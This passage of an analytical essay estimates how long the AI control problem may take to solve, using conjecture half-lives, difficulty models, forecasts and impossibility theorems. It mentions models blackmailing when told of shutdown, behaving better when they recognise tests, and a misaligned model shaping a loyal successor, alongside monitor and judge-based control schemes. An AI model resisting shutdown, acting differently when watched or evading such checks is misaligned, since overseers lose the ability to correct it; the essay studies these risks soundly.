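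AI Impacts estimated how long conjectures stay open with a Kaplan-Meier estimator, a method that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Averaging the times for the solved conjectures would be misleading, since it would leave out the ones that have stayed open longest. For each age at which somebody resolved a conjecture, the method calculates what fraction of the conjectures known to have been open until that age remained open past it. Multiplying the fractions for all ages up to a given time gives the share of conjectures still open after that time. Unresolved conjectures are included up to their current age.

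An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the result closely. Half of the conjectures are still open after 117 years, a quarter after 234, and the chance of a resolution in the next year is the same for an old conjecture as for a new one. Over ten years that chance is:

1 − 2^(−10/117) ≈ 6%

If the control problem were a typical conjecture from this list, there would be a 94% chance of it remaining unsolved after ten years.

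Bergal warns that the sample is probably biased in several ways. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the half-life look too short. They may also be more likely to remember hard conjectures, which would make it look too long. Very recent solutions may get extra attention, and the last hundred years of the data contain few points. It is hard to say which bias is largest. The list also stops before AI systems began to settle famous conjectures, so the half-life may no longer hold even for mathematics.

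Six per cent in ten years is far below the log-uniform model's estimates of 21% for a fixed field of 1,000 people and 55% for one that doubles every two years. Most of the disagreement comes from measuring in years rather than in effort. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, an essay on choosing between causes, points out that the number of mathematicians has grown roughly exponentially while the share of open conjectures resolved each year has stayed about constant, so each doubling of effort has resolved a similar share.

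This makes it possible to estimate α from data, as Cotton-Barratt suggested. A constant chance of solution per year and exponentially growing effort give a Pareto distribution, in which α is the doubling time of total effort divided by the half-life. If mathematicians' total effort doubled every 20 years (an assumed figure), α is 20 ÷ 117, or 0.17. In the researcher-year example, this gives an 11% chance of a solution by 10,000 researcher-years and 32% by 50,000, quite close to the results from the invented box.

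The two methods can therefore give nearly the same estimate of how much a doubling of effort helps. Their estimates in years differ because AI safety has grown much faster than mathematics. The figures based on researcher-years are the better starting point if progress depends mainly on the amount of work, and the 6% figure is better if it depends mainly on ideas having time to mature.

### One problem or many

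All of these methods treat the control problem as a single problem with a single difficulty, which may be wrong. A commenter on the essay about tractability suggests that alignment might be several problems and that nobody has yet stated it rigorously, and takes both as signs that it is especially hard.

The chance of success depends on whether every part of the problem must be solved or one is enough. Suppose there are two independent problems like the one in the example, each with 5,000 researcher-years already spent on it. By the time the total for each reaches 50,000, each has a 43% chance of having been solved. The chance that both have been solved is 19%, and the chance that at least one has is 68%. Several of Bostrom's methods look like alternatives, since a well-chosen set of goals might make boxing unnecessary. Other parts look like joint requirements, since a company that can give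 a system good goals still has a problem if it can't tell whether it has succeeded.

When a problem requires solving every part, finishing most of them may be less encouraging than it looks. Cotton-Barratt notes that one sub-question may contain nearly all of the difficulty. This will be common if difficulties vary over several powers of ten. For example, if three parts take 2,000, 9,000 and 300,000 researcher-years, the whole problem takes 311,000, and a field that has finished the two easier parts has done less than 4% of the work.

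The outlook is better if each part is useful by itself. In a second essay, Cotton-Barratt considers a field of separate problems whose difficulties are spread over several powers of ten, with benefits unrelated to difficulty. The field has about as many problems between 100 and 1,000 units of difficulty as between 10 and 100. The harder group takes ten times as much work and yields about the same benefit, so if researchers take the easiest problems first, each doubling of total work again brings a similar gain. People can watch this steady gain happen, whereas the smooth curve for a single problem only described their ignorance of its difficulty.

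Cotton-Barratt also considered the opposite extreme, where researchers know nothing about the problems and work on all of them equally. With 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, they have solved 16 after 200 units of work, 58 after 1,000 and 81 after 2,000. Returns in this case diminish slightly more slowly than the logarithmic rule predicts.

The argument fails if one discovery is worth far more than the rest, and Cotton-Barratt recommends the single-problem model in that case. The right model for the control problem depends on what "solved" means. Improving safeguards with each release involves many small problems. Finding a method that works on the first system nobody could correct is closer to a single large problem, because nearly succeeding might be no better than failing.

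### What progress looks like from inside

In the threshold model, researchers learn from their work only that they haven't succeeded yet. In practice they usually know more. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of fusion, where the total cost is uncertain but an extra $100 today will not produce a working reactor today. Knowing that success isn't close lowers the chance of meeting a short deadline more than a long one. If safety researchers can see that no solution will come before the total reaches 10,000 researcher-years, the chance of success by that point is zero instead of 13%, while the chance by 50,000 falls only from 43% to 35%.

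Knowledge about the structure of a problem can change the curve more than this. One comment on the tractability essay gives the example of a Covid vaccine. Increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million would not have mattered, because neither sum could supply billions of people, but increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have. The same comment calls logarithmic returns "essentially an ignorance prior", which people should drop once they understand the problem better. The control problem may also have a large, fairly predictable component of this kind, because developers have to test and adopt a method after somebody finds it.

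There may also be no plan of attack. The essay quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because they had no way to begin. Another comment cites Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who reported that the institute saw no promising angle of attack on the core problem of AI risk. Many researchers at AI companies would disagree, so it is disputed whether a doubling of effort is worth 13% or far less.

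An exchange in the same discussion comes close to explaining that dispute. It concerns a hypothetical student who has spent 100 hours on a mathematics problem without solving it. One participant thinks the chance of solving it in the next 100 hours must be above 1%, since the student might hit on a trick. Another replies that the student would already have tried every tool they know. They nearly agree that the chance depends on whether the student can learn new material. A research field can usually invent new tools, which favours the first view, but years of failure with the existing tools are still evidence for the second.

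Cotton-Barratt's update after failure assumes that researchers would recognise success. Mathematicians can, because they can check a proof, but safety researchers working on the control problem can test a method only on models they can still correct. They could therefore pass D without realising it and carry on, or believe they have passed it when they haven't. The second mistake is much more dangerous, and none of these formulas accounts for it.

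### The choice of bounds

The upper bound is the least supported number in the example, and nobody has a good way to choose it. The table below varies only the upper bound.

| Most work a solution could need | Chance by 10,000 researcher-years | Chance by 50,000 | Wait for an even chance, with 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 researcher-years | 23% | 77% | 17 years |
| 1,000,000 | 13% | 43% | 66 years |
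| 10,000,000 | 9% | 30% | 219 years |

Raising the bound a hundredfold divides the chances by about 2.5 but makes the wait nearly 13 times as long, so a model like this is unsuitable for predicting a date. Every figure in the table also assumes that a solution exists, so any doubt about that lowers the chances accordingly.

Forecasts of AGI suggest how far off such models can be. A report by Tom Davidson for the foundation Open Philanthropy used only the time, the number of researchers and the computing power that had gone into AI up to the end of 2020, together with the fact that AGI hadn't arrived. It gave AGI about an 8% chance of arriving by 2036, and between 1% and 18% under other reasonable assumptions. Several of the forecasts in the previous section now have medians before 2031. This doesn't prove the report wrong, since AGI hasn't arrived yet and an 8% chance doesn't rule it out.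 Still, people learned much more from watching AI systems improve than they could have from a tally of past effort. Watching progress on the control problem could similarly change estimates of how long it will take, in either direction.

### Setting the estimates against a deadline

These results can supply the chance of a solution by each possible deadline, the column that the first section had to make up. The deadlines and their probabilities (40%, 35% and 25%) are the same made-up ones as before.

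| Deadline | Conjecture half-life | Log-uniform, 1,000 people throughout | Log-uniform, field doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years from now | 3% | 13% | 25% |
| 15 years from now | 9% | 26% | 88% |
| 30 years from now | 16% | 37% | 100% |
| Overall chance of success | 8% | 24% | 66% |

The last column pushes the model too far. It reaches certainty after about 17 years only because the field would have grown to nearly 350,000 people and used up the whole range. Without that column, the overall chance still varies by a factor of three.

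The estimates for an early deadline are closer together, and they are all low. Christiano sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By then, the fixed field would have a 9% chance of a solution, the growing field 14%, and a typical conjecture 2%. Someone who expects such a deadline and still thinks success is likely must believe something these models leave out. They might think the solution is already close, that an easier standard is good enough, or that AI systems will soon do most of the work.

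The models are more useful for estimating the value of extra effort. If the field stays at 1,000 people, the deadline is five years away and a funder pays for 100 more researchers over that time, the total at the deadline rises from 10,000 researcher-years to 10,500, and the chance of success rises by 0.9 percentage points. The gain would be 1.6 points with an upper bound of 100,000 researcher-years and 0.6 points with one of 10,000,000. A funder can compare a gain of roughly one percentage point with other uses of the money, even without knowing whether a 50% chance of success is 17 or 219 years away.

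## How long do researchers and forecasters expect it to take?

Thousands of people have forecast when AGI will arrive, but hardly anyone has forecast when researchers will solve the control problem. The best-known date for a solution was a target OpenAI set itself in 2023.

### OpenAI's four-year goal

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) announced a team that would try to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" within four years. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Jan Leike, then head of alignment, would lead it. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over the four years. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), Leike called this the largest investment in alignment ever made, and probably more than humanity had previously spent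 on the subject.

OpenAI admitted that it had no way of controlling a superintelligence. Companies train chatbots partly by having people rate their answers, which stops working once people can't tell which answers are good. OpenAI therefore planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on a huge scale to work out how to align much more capable systems.

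Most of the plan was about making that automated researcher trustworthy. The team would develop a training method in which AI systems help people judge work that is too hard to judge alone, and study how well good behaviour carries over to tasks nobody can check. It would then search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train some models to be misaligned, to test whether its methods caught them. Leike said in an interview with Filan (2023), *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that these models would get harmless secret goals, such as persuading a person to say a certain catchphrase.

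In a footnote, OpenAI added that solving the problem would include convincing the machine learning and safety communities that the solution worked. Leike told Filan that he worried more about people not knowing how aligned systems were than about systems not being aligned enough. A company might then be fairly sure that a system was safe while some experts still had doubts and every week of delay cost it a billion dollars.

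The four-year goal was based more on when a solution might be needed than on how long the work would take. Leike said the team wanted a goal that felt achievable but would still be useful if AI progressed very fast. Working backwards from mid-2027, he wanted to have the automated researcher mostly finished by mid-2026 and to have a good idea of which techniques would align it by mid-2025. That left about two years for the open research questions, and the remaining work would be mainly engineering. If AI models weren't good enough at research, the project would take longer, but the problem would also be less urgent. If the models were good enough and the team still missed its goal, it would tell the public and then look for more time or another approach.

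Mid-2027 is the date by which Leike thought people might need a solution, so it is weak evidence about how long a solution will take. His opinion that the problem was "very tractable" is more relevant, but he didn't put a probability on it.

### What happened to the programme

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it. Sutskever and Leike had just left, and the company moved the remaining 25 or so members to other work.

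For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about six people who knew the team's work. They said the team never got close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down its requests for more computing power. One said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. Five said the problem got worse after Sutskever and other board members tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, while another said it had been there from the start. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions, but Leike had written publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute".

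Even if OpenAI had fully kept its promise, the promise would have been less generous than it sounded, because the 20% referred to the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. If its computing power had then grown tenfold, the same amount would have been 2% of the new total.

In December 2023 the team published experiments on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said that the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. The failure is therefore weak evidence about how hard the problem is, because nobody tried to solve it with the planned resources. It does suggest that estimates of how long a solution will take should allow for sponsors changing their minds.

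Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike's resignation by describing an approach that relied more on testing models under development than on theories about how to make future models safe. OpenAI kept the idea of an automated researcher, and in October 2025 Altman said the company would have a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028, according to a TechCrunch headline reproduced by Metaculus. That is at least a year and a half later than Leike's date for an automated alignment researcher. Singh reports no date for Pachocki's similar proposal of September 2026, only a hope that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share a safety standard.

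Leike now works on the same plan at Anthropic. In January 2026 he reported in *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) that an automated alignment researcher was "in sight". Anthropic's model Claude was already writing almost all of his team's research code and doing most of the work of reading other models' transcripts. His 2023 schedule was therefore not far off on the models' ability, but the research on how to supervise them went less well. His team spent much of 2025 on tasks whose results are hard to judge, made little progress, and didn't really know why. He still called aligning a superintelligence "an unsolved problem", with a year and a half left until the schedule's end in mid-2027.

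### A guess of 2037

A rare direct estimate of when alignment will be solved comes from a meeting of fourteen people in London in summer 2022 to discuss AI safety. They all drew their forecasts for AGI on a whiteboard, then tried to do the same for a solution to alignment. Very few had thought about that question before, and those who gave an answer arrived at 2037.

*Safety timelines* (Apart Research, 2022) assumed a bell curve for the date of a solution, centred on 2037 with a standard deviation of 10 years. It compared random dates drawn from this curve with random dates from the Metaculus forecast for "weak" AGI, and the solution came first 59% of the time.

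A commenter objected that the two dates aren't independent. The curve is also too wide on the early side, because it gives a 7% chance that somebody had solved alignment before the meeting took place. But the example is useful for seeing how much such a result depends on the deadline. Earlier in 2026, the Metaculus median for weak AGI was September 2027. The curve puts about 18% of its probability before that date and 16% before today. Since nobody has solved the problem yet, the chance of a solution between now and then is:

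(18% − 16%) ÷ (100% − 16%) ≈ 2%

Using November 2029 instead, the late end of the Metaculus range, gives about 10%. The estimate of how long alignment will take has not changed, but the forecast dates for AGI are now much earlier.

### The one per cent forecast

In December 2024, 212 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the control problem be solved* gave a median chance of 1% that a solution would come before weak AGI. The mean was 4.5%. A small group of optimists could explain the difference. For example, if 15 people had answered 50% and everybody else 1%, the mean would be about 4.5%.

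The question's rules make the one per cent forecast much weaker evidence that people will fail than it appears. Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* defines this kind of AGI by a set of tests that a typical college-educated person could easily pass. One is a conversation test of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots. An AI system could pass all of them and still be easy to switch off or retrain, so the real deadline could come years later.

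The question resolves as "no" if the solution arrives after AGI but before superintelligence, according to Metaculus' *AI safety and timelines*, an essay from April 2022. The essay treats this as a minor detail because forecasters at the time expected the gap between the two to last about six months. By October 2025, the median forecast for a similarly worded question was almost 33 months. Leike plans to do much of the work roughly between AGI and superintelligence, so the plan could succeed completely and the question would still resolve as "no".

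The same essay gives the forecast as 10% in April 2022, so the forecast fell tenfold in under three years. Part of the fall must be due to there being less time left before AGI was expected. The median forecast for weak AGI was about 2037 when the essay appeared. By autumn 2024 it was April 2028, according to figures listed with another Metaculus question, Haifisch's *Will an oracle superintelligence be developed before a general superintelligence?* The expected time remaining therefore fell from about 15 years to three and a half. In the previous section's log-uniform model, with 1,000 researchers throughout, that change lowers the chance of success from 26% to 10%. This is much less than a tenfold fall, so forecasters probably also became more pessimistic about the problem or read the question's rules more strictly.

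Most forecasters also have little incentive to work out whether the chance is 1% or 4%. They compete for points and reputation, and anyone who sees that "no" is the safe answer can enter 1% and expect a good score. Those who think an unsolved control problem would soon kill everyone have even less reason to care about their points.

Metaculus forecasters clearly don't equate "unsolved" with disaster. In April 2022 they gave a 59% chance that superintelligence, if it arrived, would turn out well, far more than their 10% for a solution before AGI. A question listed beside will_aldred (2024), *Five years after AGI, will AI philosophical competence be solved?*, had a 1.8% chance of human extinction within five years of AGI. (That number has a worse incentive problem, since nobody would be left to lose points for it.)

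The estimate depends considerably on a market's rules. *Will AGI create a consensus among experts*, a small play-money market, allows an extra year after AGI and requires only that leading researchers and leading AI systems say they have agreed on a clear plan for keeping further development safe. Its probability stood at 35%, but few people traded in it, so the exact figure means little.

Forecasts of whether a later AGI would be safer are another indirect clue. In Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend* (2022), forecasters put the risk at 50% if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2029, 28% if it arrives in the 2030s, 16% in the two decades after that and 15% in the rest of the century. If these differences mostly reflect safety work, the forecasters expected most of the useful progress by about 2040 and almost none from further delay. However, a later AGI might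 also be safer because slow progress gives governments more time, or because it would be a different kind of system.

### Surveys of researchers

Surveys of people who work on alignment avoid some of these problems, but their samples are small and self-selected. The most relevant is Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, which covers about 125 alignment researchers. Their company, AE Studio, recruited nearly all of them through posts on two online forums, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and donated $40 to charity for each eligible response.

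On a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", respondents most often chose "somewhat disagree" for the statement that current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI. They also tended to think that existing research left out many plausible approaches, and more than 60% supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a longer account of the same results, adds that respondents were more enthusiastic about testing models and studying how they work inside than about getting AI to solve the problem (Superalignment was the main example).

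Most of them did not expect AGI within five years. If the same people also thought research was not on track, they must have expected a solution to take more than five years at the existing pace, until after early 2029. Leike's target was two years earlier. But "somewhat disagree" is a mild answer, and the respondents were more hopeful about making significant progress before AGI than they thought their colleagues were.

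Most respondents were under 30, and about 60% had been involved in alignment for less than two years, though 18% led or helped lead an alignment organisation. AE Studio favours neglected approaches to alignment and cites the results as a reason to fund them, which may have influenced its interpretation. The answers also predate most of the progress that made some researchers optimistic in early 2026.

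Most surveys of the wider field have not asked how long the control problem will take to solve. In a 2016 survey by AI Impacts, two thirds of machine learning researchers said that the risk described by Stuart Russell, a prominent AI professor, was at least moderately important. A third thought it at least as valuable to work on as other problems in the field. These answers don't show how long the work will take, since an important problem can be easy to solve.

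None of the surveys included a question about how much work solving the problem would take. *How hard a problem is alignment?* suggests a comparison with the Apollo programme, which cost about $200 billion in today's money. At an assumed $500,000 per researcher-year, that would pay for 400,000 researcher-years, which is towards the top of the range in the previous section's example. The essay also raises the possibility that the problem is impossible.

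### Opinion in 2026

Individual researchers have said more about this than the surveys cover. Some of them seem to disagree widely, but they disagree much less about current models.

| | What looks good | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Adrià Garriga-Alonso | Current models are "basically" aligned | Forecasts of what future AGIs will be like, so that people can fix problems early |
| Jan Leike | Current models have improved a lot | A way to supervise models whose work people can't understand |
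| David Dalrymple | Current models are more aligned than he expected | Science that could guarantee an advanced system is reliable |
| Evan Hubinger | Current models are quite well aligned | A plan for superintelligence |

Leike has the most detailed evidence for the middle column. Anthropic uses an AI agent to tempt a model into misbehaving, for instance by saying it is about to be shut down, and another model judges the result. Scores on this test improved greatly during 2025, and models from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards almost never took the kinds of harmful action that had worried people most, such as blackmail. Leike calls the test very imperfect and thinks models sometimes behave better because they recognise that they are being tested, but he believes this explains only a small part of the improvement.

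Garriga-Alonso draws the strongest conclusion from such results, that alignment is nearly solved. He argues that each aligned model can help align the next, slightly more capable one, so no large leap is needed. But he admits in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* that he is not fully convinced, and in *Adrià Garriga-Alonso*, a profile for a research training programme, he still lists aligning future models as work to be done. He also told Anthropic's researchers to carry on, because everyone would be "in terrible shape" if they all quit.

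He made that remark in a discussion of Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* (2025), where the two nearly identified their disagreement. Hubinger also hopes that each model will help with the next one, and put the chance of each disaster scenario in the post below 50%. But a misaligned model would only have to help design its successor and make it loyal to the first model's goals, rather than take over the world itself. Hubinger also expects the gap in ability between successive models to keep growing, which would make each step harder to supervise.

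Another participant disputed this last point. Benchmark scores have been rising in a roughly straight line, which suggests steps of constant size. Hubinger pointed out that the length of tasks models can complete and AI companies' revenue are both growing exponentially. Nobody knows how to convert any of these measures into the difficulty of supervising a model, so they don't settle the question. Hubinger also argued, more practically, that Anthropic still relied heavily on people to catch alignment problems, and Garriga-Alonso agreed that this counted against his own view.

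Dalrymple, a programme director at the British research agency ARIA, said in January 2026 that the science needed to guarantee that advanced AI systems are reliable would probably not arrive in time, given the economic pressure, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's report on a Guardian interview. In the same month he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress, as Transformer reports. These views are consistent if people can probably survive without a guarantee. Dalrymple proposes controlling AI systems and limiting the harm they do as the next best thing, and he is optimistic about using weaker but trusted AI models to watch stronger ones.

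Hubinger sounded much more alarmed than Dalrymple in September 2026, writing that Anthropic was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at above 10%, which is fairly close to the top of Dalrymple's range, although ">10%" has no upper limit. Their tones differ partly because Dalrymple's estimate had fallen a long way, and partly because Hubinger was discussing whether the problem will be solved.

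### Different dates or different standards

None of these four researchers gives a date for a solution, so their expected timelines have to be inferred from what they say is missing. Dalrymple and Hubinger set demanding standards and think researchers may not meet them in time. Leike aims only for safely handing the research over to AI systems, which he thinks could be close, and Garriga-Alonso needs only methods that keep working from one release to the next. Even someone who agrees with all four about the facts of early 2026 would estimate a different solution time depending on which standard they used.

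Others think the answer depends mostly on how hard people try. Greenblatt writes that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring existential risk from misalignment down to 7%. Russell thinks safe AI is possible, but that companies won't build it without regulation. He argues that they won't because they would have to make their systems millions of times safer to reach the risk people accept from nuclear reactors. By that standard, even large improvements like those of 2025 leave nearly all of the work undone. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that alignment was improving as models became more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

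The dispute rests on a factual disagreement about how much time people will have to notice and correct mistakes. Garriga-Alonso's argument depends on progress being slow and smooth, and he expected AI to take 5 to 20 years to pass through the range of human intelligence. Leike warned in January that automated research might leave little time to work out how to align a superintelligence. By September, Hubinger was writing that self-improvement was happening faster than Anthropic had thought, and METR's November estimate of a doubling in the company's pace supports that. Progress could still be smooth at that speed, but people would have about half as long to find out what is wrong with one model before they use it to build the next.

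## Might no amount of time be enough?

The estimates so far nearly all assume that people will solve the control problem if they work on it long enough. Some writers think this is false because no solution exists. Others think a solution probably exists, but that people would have to try several wrong answers on a real superintelligence before finding it, and the first would kill them.

### Explaining, predicting and verifying

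Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is probably the best-known defender of the view that no solution exists. He and Tam Hunt summarize the argument in an essay for the magazine Nautilus. To control a superintelligence, people would have to explain its choices, predict what it will do, and verify that their explanations and predictions are correct. They can do each of these only imperfectly, and imperfect confidence isn't good enough when the stakes are this high. Hunt and Yampolskiy conclude that OpenAI's four-year plan to solve alignment was bound to fail.

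*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) supports the premise about prediction with a proof by contradiction. If a person could predict every decision a superintelligence makes, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can predict all its decisions.

This seems right, but control might need much less. Nobody can predict which moves a top chess program will make, but we know they will be legal because the program considers only legal moves. Similarly, controlling a superintelligence requires knowing that it won't do certain things, such as resist being switched off, and the proof doesn't rule out knowing this.

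The premise about explanation is that some decisions have no explanation that is both completely accurate and simple enough for a person to understand. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, argues for this partly on the grounds that a human brain has a finite number of possible states and some possible minds have far more, so no human can hold a complete picture of them. No human can hold a complete picture of a modern computer chip either, but engineers still make chips that do arithmetic reliably because they understand a simplified description of each part. It is less clear whether a superintelligence would have such a description, because engineers design a chip part by part, whereas nobody designs the inside of a trained AI model.

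Verification has limits because people make mistakes when checking proofs and software, and because an AI system may keep changing after they check it. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks several people's arguments about AI risk into premises, includes Yampolskiy's comparison of a "perpetual safety machine" to a perpetual motion machine. The safety machine would have to be the most complex software ever written and still have no bugs for a hundred years or more. There would be no second chance after a failure, and a system that modifies itself could store some of its code outside the part that people inspect.

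The conclusion relies heavily on the demand for certainty. Suppose, with invented figures, that a controlled superintelligence has a 0.1% chance of escaping control each year. The chance that it escapes is about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years, so Yampolskiy is right that a small, steady risk becomes a large one. But the risk could fall as people learn more. If it fell by 2% a year, the total chance of escape over all future time would be only about 5%. Somebody could reasonably refuse to build a superintelligence with a 5% chance of disaster, but that wouldn't show that the control problem has no solution in Carlsmith's sense, which doesn't require certainty.

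Yampolskiy also tries to prove that control and safety conflict. Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for orders, because exercise would be good for them.

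Yampolskiy argues against explicit control with a paradox: an AI system that receives the order "Disobey!" breaks it whether it obeys or not. This proves that no system can follow every order that can be put into words, but a system that ignored contradictory orders and reliably stopped when told to could still be corrected. He also points out that people are no longer in charge under delegated control. Implicit and aligned control are closer to what most researchers want, and Yampolskiy gives no separate proof against them. He describes them as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control.

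Yampolskiy adds that nobody has proved that the problem is solvable, and that people who think it is should have to prove it before anyone builds a superintelligence. But in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that calling the problem impossible is a claim about every design anyone will ever think of, and that one working design would refute it. Who should bear the burden of proof matters for deciding what companies should be allowed to do, but it doesn't affect whether a solution exists.

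### A theorem about all programs

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) gives a more exact argument that starts from the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever.

A perfect harm checker, which could tell whether running any given program would harm people, can't exist. Suppose somebody had one. For any program T, they could write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then, if T stops, does something harmful. The new program harms people exactly when T stops, so they could use the checker to find out whether any given program stops, which Turing proved is impossible.

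To apply this to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, with input as complicated as the state of the world. Deciding whether it will do harm would then be as hard as deciding the same thing for every program.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, gives the standard reply. The theorem is about a procedure that works on every program, but people only need to check the system they are building. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof, even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Engineers have similarly verified important properties of whole operating systems. Yampolskiy accepts this point and writes that the 2021 proof works "only for arbitrary programs".

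Alfonseca and colleagues had expected this objection. They answer that formal verification, the mathematical checking of software, works only on very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a system that helps with epidemics or poverty couldn't be so restricted. CSER replies that a system can be able to run any program without running arbitrary ones. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program in principle, but mostly carries out ones that serve a purpose.

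The reply is logically sound. Another reason to accept it is that the theorem rules out only a checker that never makes a mistake in either direction. A cautious checker can block every program it can't clear. It will block many harmless programs, but it doesn't have to let any harmful ones through.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, describe two ways of building such systems. One is to start with components that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, which yields infinitely many provably aligned systems. The other is to add a judge, a program that examines each output and replaces any bad one with a harmless default. This works only if the model always finishes, since otherwise the judge may never get an output to examine. A chatbot that always finishes may run forever when somebody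 puts it in a loop to make an agent, so Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces it to stop.

With the judge, people also don't have to test every input in advance. That would be hopeless, because an input of 300 bits, or about 38 characters of text, has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe.

This reply answers the theorem but leaves most of the original problem unsolved, because somebody still has to write the judge. Melo and colleagues say that this is the main difficulty in practice. The judge would need to recognise harm in the work of a system more intelligent than the people who wrote the judge, such as a hidden flaw in a new chip design that looks fine.

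Current AI products make the reply somewhat harder to use. A language model on its own does a limited amount of computation for each word, but *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) points out that it can carry out any computation once connected to an external memory. Companies now sell agents built roughly this way, so they are moving away from CSER's suggestion of an AI system that can't run arbitrary programs. This doesn't prove that agents are dangerous, because an ordinary laptop with unlimited storage could also run any program.

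*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends the argument to systems that rewrite themselves. People may be able to certify one fixed system at one moment, although even that can take an impossible amount of computation, just as chess is finite but far too large to search completely. But no algorithm can certify in advance, for every such system, that it will still be safe after its next change. Using a second AI system as a supervisor doesn't help, because one capable enough for the job would itself need a supervisor, and so on without end.

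Gumbau Mezquita writes that, for a fixed system, people have to choose among three requirements because no verifier can meet them all. It would have to approve only safe systems, approve every safe system, and be fast enough to use. To stay safe, people can give up the second requirement and let an AI system make only the changes they can show to be safe. Its developer would then have to accept slower improvement and might fall behind a less careful competitor. Gumbau Mezquita adds that the result doesn't mean self-modifying systems are unsafe.

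Another response is to accept the impossibility and look for something weaker than control. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) also argue that perfect alignment is mathematically unattainable, and propose having many AI agents with different aims keep each other in check. In their experiment, chatbots held ten ethical debates, and models with openly available weights changed their opinions more often than proprietary ones. This provides very little evidence on whether rival superintelligences would restrain one another, or whether people would do well if they did.

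These theorems show that no general test can approve every safe AI system and reject every unsafe one, so no amount of time would be enough to meet a standard that requires such a test. They are much weaker evidence against the existence of a method for building one safe system, or for safely handing the research over to AI systems near the human level.

### What failure so far shows

A planner who isn't convinced by these arguments might still want to allow for the chance that they are right. In the earlier example, difficulty is log-uniform between 1,000 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, and researchers have spent 5,000 without success. Suppose that, before any work began, the planner had also assigned a 20% chance (an invented figure) that the problem is insoluble.

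If a solution exists, the chance that researchers would not have found it yet is ln(200) ÷ ln(1,000), or 77%. If none exists, the chance is 100%. Bayes' rule then gives the new chance that the problem is insoluble:

0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.77) ≈ 25%

So 5,000 researcher-years of failure raise the figure by only about five percentage points. Failure is weak evidence because it was the likely result either way. The table gives the same calculation for other starting guesses and much longer periods of failure.

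| Work done without success | Starting guess of 5% | Starting guess of 20% | Starting guess of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 researcher-years | 6% | 25% | 57% |
| 50,000 | 11% | 37% | 70% |
| 500,000 | 34% | 71% | 91% |

If the starting guess is a 20% chance that the problem is insoluble, it would take nearly 180,000 researcher-years of failure to raise that chance above 50%. At present the starting guess matters far more than the record of failure. If only a fifth of the work so far was relevant to controlling a superintelligence, the useful total is 1,000 researcher-years, which is the bottom of the range, and the chance stays at 20%.

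In a passage quoted by Yampolskiy, Christiano agrees that early failures are poor evidence of difficulty unless they lead towards a proof of impossibility. He thinks clean algorithmic problems are usually either solvable within ten years or provably impossible. If the clean versions of alignment were impossible, he would expect a messier problem that takes more effort but consists mostly of a long list of fairly easy tasks. Ten years seems optimistic compared with the 117-year half-life of famous mathematical conjectures, though those are famous partly because they are hard.

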